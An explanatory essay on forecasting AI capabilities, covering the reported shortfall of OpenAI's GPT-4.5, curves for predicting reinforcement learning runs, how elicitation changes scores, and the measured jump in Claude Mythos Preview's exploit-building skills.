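Developers had to pay 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o for that advantage, according to Kahn's *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025). Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it wouldn't "crush benchmarks", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025). Kahn also noticed that OpenAI first stated in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, then deleted the line within hours without a clear explanation.

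When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it said it might not keep the model in the API, because running it took a lot of computing power that the company also needed to build new models. The decision to withdraw it suggests that the model wasn't worth its running costs to OpenAI, but doesn't show that the training forecast was wrong.

### What the reports about Orion rest on

The claim that Orion fell short first appeared in The Information, a technology news site, in November 2024. According to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who later used or tested it said the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some researchers thought it wasn't reliably better than its predecessor at certain tasks, and one employee cited coding.

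Bloomberg followed with *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024), in which two anonymous people said Orion had not reached the performance OpenAI wanted. In NDTV's republished copy, two people attributed Orion's poor coding partly to a lack of code to train on. After the release, two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. This conflicts with Chen's account, in which the name 4.5 followed from the trend.

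Similar reports from three news organisations are better evidence than one report, but their sources are anonymous and may overlap. The published accounts don't say what the "desired performance" was. It could have been a forecast from small runs, a target chosen to justify the cost, or a general hope that the model would be as big a leap as GPT-4. A shortfall would be a failure of prediction only if the desired performance was a forecast. The early reports also describe a model that OpenAI was still working on, months before it released GPT-4.5.

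OpenAI declined to comment on the reports. Altman posted "There is no wall" on X, and an OpenAI employee quoted by Marketing AI Institute wrote that the traditional scaling laws were "absolutely still a thing". Neither reply addressed what the employees had said about Orion, because the scaling laws could hold even if the model was bad at coding.

### A model on its curve, and expectations that were too high

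GPT-4 was always likely to look like a bigger advance than GPT-4.5, since by OpenAI's convention compute grew about 100 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and ten times from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Suppose the exponent in the scaling law is −0.10, as in the invented example for GPT-4, and call GPT-3's gap above the minimum loss 1.

| Model | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) | Gap above the minimum loss | Fall since the previous model |
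|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1 | 1.00 | |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

In this example, GPT-4.5 is exactly on the curve, but its loss falls only about a third as much as GPT-4's did. Employees who expected a second improvement of the same size would be disappointed even though nothing had gone wrong.

An early result may have encouraged them. Anonymous staff said Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's compute, Orion had already used 2.5 times as much, and the rest of the run would only increase that fourfold. Loss often falls a little faster near the end, when developers lower the learning rate, but a fourfold increase in compute was unlikely to improve the model as much as an earlier hundredfold increase had.

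Users also had newer models than GPT-4 to compare GPT-4.5 with, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models in the intervening two years. They therefore never made the direct comparison with GPT-4 that would have shown the effect of ten times the compute. The blogger tmychow tried to estimate the expected effect in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The post fits a trend from training compute to benchmark scores using eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, then extends it to an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's scores are on or above that trend.

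This is the best public evidence that GPT-4.5 performed as expected, but it isn't strong. The compute figure is an estimate, and the fit came after the scores were known. One reader of the post also pointed out that post-training has become more effective since GPT-4, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people watch. Better post-training could have raised GPT-4.5's scores to the trend even if pre-training had produced smaller gains than it used to.

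### A curve that measured the wrong thing for buyers

The other reading is that the loss was on target but may have been a poor guide to value. Many of GPT-4.5's improvements were hard to notice. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* observes that the two OpenAI emphasised, fewer invented facts and better emotional intelligence, are hard to judge by trying the model. Customers who wanted working code could get it from cheaper models.

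The cheaper models matter because GPT-4.5's value depended on the alternatives. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024, OpenAI could have reached the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The project that became GPT-4.5 started about two years before its release, when OpenAI knew a large new computing cluster was coming. Even with a perfect forecast of the model's loss in 2023, OpenAI could not have learned from it that a much cheaper method would appear before the model was finished.

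There is some evidence against this reading too. In the April conversation, OpenAI staff said people had liked GPT-4.5 much more than the company expected. The staff were talking about their own company's product, and Kahn describes plenty of disappointed users, but people did like GPT-4.5's answers somewhat better in preference tests, where they weren't paying for them.

### What evidence would settle it

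OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by releasing its original forecast for GPT-4.5, including the date, the predicted range and the text used to measure loss, along with the final result and a list of changes made during the run. Both readings assume that the loss fell within the predicted range, so both would be wrong if it didn't. Speakers in the April conversation said that the supply of some kinds of data limited GPT-4.5 more than compute did. A curve fitted to runs with plenty of data might not account for that, so a miss is at least conceivable.

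Loss on code would be especially informative. If Orion was bad at coding because it had too little code to train on, its loss on OpenAI's favourite test, the company's own codebase, should have been higher than predicted. If that loss still matched the prediction, then loss on code is a poor guide to how well a model answers coding questions, and forecasting hacking skills from it would be harder. OpenAI may also have fixed the coding problem before the release.

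OpenAI could test whether pre-training still produced useful gains by applying the same post-training to the base models of the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and comparing the results. A large difference would support Chen's claim of unchanged returns, while a small one would suggest that lower loss had become less useful.

A simpler test would offer buyers GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o at the same price and speed and record which they chose for their own work. If most chose GPT-4.5, its problem was cost, but if they were indifferent, the extra compute had mostly produced improvements they did not care about. The published preference rates fall between these outcomes, and OpenAI's testers may not have been typical customers.

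### Misses in both directions

The same Bloomberg article reported, citing three anonymous sources, that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations and that Anthropic's planned Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. The evidence that Gemini fell short is about as good as the evidence that Orion did. The Claude delay is weaker evidence of a shortfall, since a model can be late for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

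Shortfalls like these are mainly a commercial problem. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 for dangerous abilities before release, and the *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model low risk for cybersecurity and acting autonomously, and medium risk for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that had prepared for a more dangerous model would have wasted some effort, but one that underestimates its model could lack the safeguards it needs.

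If the reports and the April conversation are both accurate, OpenAI overestimated how well Orion would code but failed to foresee some of its subtler abilities. Orion therefore doesn't show that developers' forecasts tend to be too high. Lowering every forecast after a disappointment would have made OpenAI underestimate those subtler abilities even more.

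## Reasoning models: forecasting reinforcement learning runs

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.5 covered pre-training. By the time it released the model, OpenAI was getting much of its progress from a later stage, using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer. One of these models, the smaller o3-mini, scored about 50 points higher than GPT-4.5 on a mathematics contest. A scaling law fitted to pre-training runs can't predict how much reinforcement learning a developer will add later, or how well it will work.

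### What o1 changed

Much of this training uses tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns to write long chains of reasoning in which it catches its mistakes and tries other approaches.

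OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose smoothly with both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute the model used to think about each problem. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 contest, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

Gains like these can take little compute compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which was only 3.75% of the compute it had used for pre-training. With the exponent of −0.10 from the invented GPT-4 example, adding 3.75% more compute to pre-training would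 shrink the gap between the model's loss and the minimum possible loss by only about 0.4%.

The gains were also uneven across tasks. OpenAI's testers strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some writing and language tasks. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a contest for AI systems, thought o1 made far fewer mistakes when its training examples had covered similar steps. If so, a forecaster needs to know which tasks the developer plans to train on, and developers seldom publish this.

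### o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

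ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet points out that OpenAI's GPT models took four years to go from 0% to 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). Extending that trend would have given o3 a single-digit score. OpenAI may have predicted the jump from its own runs, but it doesn't seem to have published a forecast.

It is hard to say how much of the jump came from reinforcement learning. Chollet's comparison skips o1, which came out between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the model generated a lot of reasoning for each test puzzle. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that o3 scored 82.8% on a separate set of 400 public puzzles, at a cost of $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview.

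Models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for the Anthropic model of that name. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached 98%, at $0.52 per puzzle.

### What a developer can predict before reinforcement learning

Pre-training loss is still of some use. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Those with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of it to 0.99 at 10²⁰. The researchers fitted this formula:

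score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pre-training loss, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f converts L into a score at C_ref. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, which was larger for models that had seen more pre-training text. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on maths problems.

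But a developer can only work out f and g by finishing a set of reinforcement learning runs with the same recipe. For a new recipe, or a new kind of task, it cannot turn the loss into a score.

Testing a model just before reinforcement learning has had mixed success in predicting its performance afterwards. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) beforehand generally had a higher one afterwards. But *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that when models were first fine-tuned on worked examples, repeating the same examples could raise their scores before reinforcement learning but lower their final scores, so a developer who chose the highest-scoring model to train further could choose the wrong one.

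A low score beforehand doesn't rule out a later skill either. On hard puzzles, Shen's models sometimes learned to favour correct moves that they had earlier given a probability below 5%. They also became more confident in some wrong moves.

### The sigmoid curve for a run in progress

Khatri's team, from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

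R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. B is the steepness, and the higher it is, the faster the pass rate climbs around the midpoint. The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

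The largest test was a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the erratic first 1,500, put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. Refitting it to the whole run gave 65.5%. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours of a run on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, correctly forecast the run's path up to 45,000 hours. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

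The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. When the team fitted a power law, the usual curve for pre-training loss, to the same data, the estimated ceiling of the 100,000-hour run was 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered that estimate to 74%, while the sigmoid estimate stayed at 64.5%.

This is good work, but the forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. On the fitted curve, the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. If the pass rate started at 30% (an assumed figure), a forecast of no progress after the halfway point would have been off by only about 1.6 percentage points. The forecasts also covered only a doubling or tripling of compute, while those for GPT-4 and Llama 3 covered increases of 1,000 times or more.

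### Two recipes that look alike early

The sigmoid is most useful for choosing between training recipes, because a recipe that is ahead early may have a lower ceiling. In this invented example, both recipes start at 30%. Recipe X has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.5. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint of 2,900 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.36.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
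|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| 1,000 | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| 2,000 | 45.0% | 45.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| 8,000 | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| 16,000 | 58.7% | 66.4% |
| Unlimited | 60% | 70% |

For the first 2,000 hours, the two recipes' scores stay within 0.3 points of each other. Chance could shift a score by that much even with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, so the developer could not reliably tell the recipes apart by fitting curves to those hours and would have to run both for several thousand more. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about their chess models, most of which they trained too briefly to estimate a ceiling.

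The curves for real training recipes can also cross. Khatri and colleagues tried two batch sizes, meaning the amount of material the model learns from in each update. The small batch had a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 61.0%, and the large batch had a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 64.5%. If both runs started between 20% and 40%, the fitted curves imply that the large batch would fall behind at first and overtake the small one only after roughly 30,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

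Small technical details can also change the ceiling. When the team computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A forecast made before this change would have been much too low.

### Where the extrapolation breaks down

Some recipes fail before they get near a ceiling. The one Khatri's team started with became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and their version of DeepSeek's recipe after about 6,000. Before this happened, the model's answers usually grew so long that the system had to cut off 10 to 15% of them. A sigmoid can only rise towards its ceiling, so it can't predict a collapse. The accurate forecasts therefore apply to recipes the researchers had already found to be stable.

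Khatri's curves also predict scores on problems from the same collection the model trains on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on other subjects too. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, and a second copy on maths and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, which took the total compute to nearly twice that used by step 200. The forecasts were reliable for maths and for average scores, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

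They also compared the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic compute scale, which has no ceiling. The two were almost identical over the first 200 steps, then diverged. The maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the maths-and-code run levelled off as the sigmoid predicts. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta has reported straight-line gains for its model Muse Spark.

Recipe X shows how much this choice can matter. Its score rises by 7.2 points with each doubling of compute between 1,000 and 4,000 hours, so a straight line fits perfectly. Extending that line to 16,000 hours gives a prediction of 66.5%, almost 8 points above the true score and well above the ceiling.

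### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

Language models can now make such forecasts themselves. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs from public sources. (This is a different Zhao from the one who led the study of random seeds.) They tested how well forecasters could predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. The 11 language models also received the run's settings, a description and parts of its code, while curve-fitting programs received only the numbers.

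The study measures accuracy with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error / average error from repeating the last value)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and anything worse than that has a negative skill. Suppose the loss after the first fifth of a run is 3.0, and repeating that number would be off by 0.50 on average over the rest. A forecaster that is off by 0.17 has a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.50, or 0.66. To combine runs, the researchers take the geometric average of the error ratios (0.17/0.50 in this example).

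| Type of curve | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, in pre-training and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward, in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Reward is the score the model earns from the checker during training. For every 10 points of error from repeating the last reward, the best language model (Claude Opus 5) was off by 5.7 and the best curve fitter by 8.7. Part of the language model's lead came from reading the experiment's description and code, since its skill fell to 0.33 without them. Models that forecast loss curves well did not always forecast rewards well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on fine-tuning, but its skill on reinforcement learning was −0.15, which means that repeating the last value would have been more accurate.

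No method reliably flagged runs that were going to fail. Given a failing run and a healthy one at 2% of the planned budget before the failure, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At 10% of the budget before the failure, this fell to between 61% and 67%. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, none of the forecasters caught half of the failures. One simple threshold did better, but it used a measurement that had helped define many of the failures.

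All of these forecasts are made during a run, after the developer has chosen the recipe, trained the starting model and used a fifth of the budget. But one experiment tested a code change that the early curve could not reflect, because it took effect only after the first fifth of a pre-training run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. The forecasts were less useful for reinforcement learning. Using them to decide which of several related runs to continue worked no better than keeping whichever run was ahead.

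Frontier developers can probably forecast reinforcement learning runs better than outsiders because they have large private archives of similar runs. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full curves of three similar past runs cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%.

### Why a finished model has no single score

Even after training ends, a model's measured ability depends on elicitation, and OpenAI's results for o1 show how large the effect can be. The programming scores below are for a version of o1 with extra programming training, tested on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

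| Test | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | One attempt per problem | 74% |
| AIME 2024 | Most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| AIME 2024 | Best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a scoring program | 93% |
| Programming olympiad | 50 submissions per problem, picked at random | 156 points |
| Programming olympiad | 50 submissions per problem, picked using tests and a scoring program | 213 points |
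| Programming olympiad | 10,000 submissions per problem | 362 points |

The last result was above the gold medal threshold, while 213 points was about average for the human contestants. The model's parameters were the same in all three programming tests.

More thinking time helps because the model can work in smaller steps and go back over its mistakes. More attempts help because they raise the chance of at least one success. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 independent tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for code with good tests and hard for an essay. Tools can help with this, since a model that can run its own program can read the error message and fix the bug. A better prompt may help just by telling the model to use a method it already knows.

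Whether reinforcement learning appears to help can depend on how many attempts the model gets. On most of the maths tests Cheng and colleagues used, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed in one attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 1,024. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, it raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. The model still did better on BoxNet with 1,024 attempts before reinforcement learning than with one attempt after it.

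A forecast has to specify thinking time and tools as well as the number of attempts. o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, so an exact forecast of the first score would have been 11.8 points too low for the second. More careful testing can't remove this uncertainty, because people may build better tools and prompts after the release. The problem is worse for dangerous skills, where an attacker may be willing to spend far more on one target than the developer spent on the whole test. It is especially serious for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and can keep trying until one does.

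## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: hacking skills that were not a training target

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than any it had built before. Largely for that reason, the company decided not to release it to the public and instead gave access to selected partners, who use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said it had not set out to teach the model to hack. Someone who tracked only the general ability of Anthropic's models would have expected an improvement, but probably not such a large one in hacking.

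### What Anthropic aimed for and what it expected

To attack a program, someone usually has to find a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the code, and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Mythos Preview's biggest measured gains were in building exploits.

Anthropic's security researchers published their test results on the day of the announcement. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and said the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

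This is plausible, since someone who can work out why a program crashes is partway to exploiting the crash. But training that didn't "explicitly" target hacking could still have included related tasks. Anthropic keeps its mix of training data private, so outsiders can't tell how close its coding tasks came to security work.

The statement also leaves open whether Anthropic foresaw the skills. A developer that trains a model to write better code can expect it to get better at hacking too, without aiming for that. Anthropic came closest to stating such an expectation publicly in a post about the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had worked with Anthropic to fix flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

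The prediction was right, but it doesn't count as a forecast made before training. The Firefox work became public on 6 March, when Axios published *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). By then, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for ten days, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Whoever wrote the post may already have seen what the model could do. The post also included no date for the change or estimate of its size.

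Early signs during training that the model would be very capable worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic describes these as signs of strong general ability, not of hacking skill. It doesn't seem to have published any forecast of the model's hacking skills from before training, though it may have made one privately.

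Opus 4.6 had built a working Firefox exploit twice in several hundred attempts, which was a weak early sign of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Hu and colleagues' method for forecasting emergent abilities uses rare successes like these, but it needs success rates from several models, because a single rate near zero doesn't establish a trend.

### How large the step was

The improvement over Opus 4.6 varies greatly between tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran the cyber range, in which the model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. The other results come from Anthropic's system card, Carlini's team and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a later post by Anthropic staff (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

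| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known vulnerabilities) | 67% | 83% |
| AISI's cyber range, average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's cyber range, complete attacks in ten attempts | 0 | 3 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym, successes on 898 vulnerabilities | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full success on 41 vulnerabilities | 0 | 21 |

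Mythos Preview's score was about a quarter higher on CyberGym and more than ten times higher on ExploitGym. A test that a model has nearly mastered can show little further improvement. In the extreme case of Cybench, Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 challenges that Anthropic used, and Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative.

How large the improvement looks also depends on the scoring, as it did in the dispute over emergent abilities. On the cyber range, Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps than Opus 4.6 on average. Opus 4.6 never completed the full attack, while Mythos Preview did so in three in ten attempts.

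But scoring doesn't explain the whole jump. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program, so partial success counts. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3 and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and reached level 5 on ten programs. A forecaster who saw Opus 4.6's single crash at level 3 would have had little reason to expect ten at level 5.

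If Mythos Preview's 181 successes against Firefox came from the 250 trials described in the system card, its success rate was 72%. Nearly all of them used the same two flaws, so they do not represent 181 different exploits. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than Anthropic's earlier models. Overall, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

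AISI's range was also easier than a well-run company network. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But the model was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

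AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It completed the range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. With only ten attempts, the increase from three to six on the first range could be chance, but the success on the second makes a real improvement more likely. A forecast for "Mythos Preview" would therefore have had to specify the checkpoint.

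### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Comparing models on separate tests soon becomes confusing, because developers use different tests and the older ones fill up. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. A common form of the method is:

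expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a determines how sharply scores rise as capability approaches and passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program estimates C for every model, and D and a for every benchmark, by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. This works even when most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks.

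For example, suppose a is 0.1 and three benchmarks have difficulties of 130, 150 and 170.

| Benchmark difficulty | Score of a model at 150 | Score of a model at 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 95% |
| 150 | 50% | 73% |
| 170 | 12% | 27% |

The easiest benchmark barely separates the two models. If nearly all the available tests are this easy for a new model, its index score will be very uncertain.

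The formula also gives each model only one C. This works well when models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If a model is unusually good at hacking, its hacking scores will raise its C somewhat, but they will still be higher than the formula predicts, because C also has to fit the model's scores on all the other tests.

### The bend in Anthropic's own index

Section 2.3.6 of the system card introduces Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks link the internal and public data, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

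Anthropic built the AECI to detect whether its models were improving faster than before, not to forecast a model before training. Anthropic plotted the score of each new best Claude model against time, split the plot at a breakpoint and fitted a straight line to each part. It then divided the later line's slope by the earlier line's. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

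That range is wide partly because the later part of the plot contains few models. Suppose the index had been rising by 1 point a month, and a new model released two months after the last one scored 6 points higher instead of the expected 2. If the breakpoint is set at the previous model, the later slope is 3 points a month and the ratio is 3. If it is set six months before that, the rise is 12 points in eight months, or 1.5 a month, and the ratio is 1.5. The new model is 4 points above trend in both cases. A ratio of 4.3 therefore doesn't mean that progress has permanently become 4.3 times faster, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the steeper trend will continue.

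The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the error bars are large, and Anthropic says a different reasonable selection of tests could raise or lower the result. Anthropic recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

Anthropic investigated whether AI had caused the acceleration by doing the company's research, because its safety policy has a capability threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It concluded that AI had not, after interviewing the people involved and attributing the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from the weaker models of the time. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence but the hardest to show publicly, because the research is secret. Outside reviewers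 received some further details.

Anthropic also considered how much Mythos Preview itself might speed up later research. In a survey, technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. But experiments also need computing power, and the company calculated that staff would have to become roughly 40 times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, a fourfold gain would therefore speed it up by only about 30%. The fourfold estimate may itself be wrong, because people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

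If Anthropic's explanation is right, extending the old trend would have missed the jump because the trend did not reflect the new research. Anthropic's researchers may have predicted better, since they had presumably tried their ideas on smaller models first and could have expected a gain in general ability that outsiders had no way to foresee.

### The Institute's trend and Marcus's objection

AISI had been tracking hacking skills separately. It estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach 2.8-hour tasks after a year at the first rate and 5.9-hour tasks at the second.

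Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI could not say exactly by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI had also limited how much text the models could process, because without the limit their success rates were too high for it to calculate a task length. It did not know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it said the fitted curve was not a prediction.

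In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of claims about AI progress, accepted that Mythos was very good at coding compared with its predecessors. But he pointed out that it was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, which covers much more than coding, and he saw no evidence that it was an important step towards broad superintelligence.

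Marcus was relying on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, who had tried to convert Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Mythos scored above the trend for Anthropic's own models but not above the trend for all companies' models together, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's and Mythos was only narrowly ahead. If OpenAI's best model scored 158 and Anthropic's best scored 152, for example, a new Claude model at 160 would be an eight-point jump for Anthropic but a two-point advance for the industry.

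Marcus's claim is therefore compatible with the bend that Anthropic found, but the evidence for the claim is fairly weak. Naam's conversion links two scales that Anthropic says are not directly comparable, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has questioned whether the analysis is meaningful. AISI's claim is better supported, because AISI tested the models itself and they also clearly improved on the cyber ranges.

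AISI can be right about hacking even if Marcus is right about the general index. Suppose an index is a simple average of a model's level on 50 tests, three of which involve building exploits. On the existing trend, the next model should gain 4 points on every test. Instead, it gains 4 points on 47 tests and 24 points on each of the three exploit tests. The average gain is (47 × 4 + 3 × 24) / 50, or 5.2 points, which is only 1.2 points above trend. That is easily within the error bars of a real index, although the exploit tests rose six times as much as expected.

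The real index is more complicated than an average, but it has the same weakness. A developer could have predicted Mythos Preview's general score exactly without knowing whether the model would build two Firefox exploits or 181.

### An index for hacking alone

A month after Marcus wrote, Epoch AI tested this more directly in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), using an index built from about fifteen hacking and security benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

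| Measure | What it covers | Where Mythos Preview stood |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | General ability, Anthropic's models | Later slope 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one |
| ECI, as converted by Naam | General ability, all companies' models | Not far off trend, according to Marcus |
| AISI's task lengths | Hacking tasks of up to 12 hours | Well above the trends of both estimates |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | About fifteen security benchmarks | About seven months ahead of trend |

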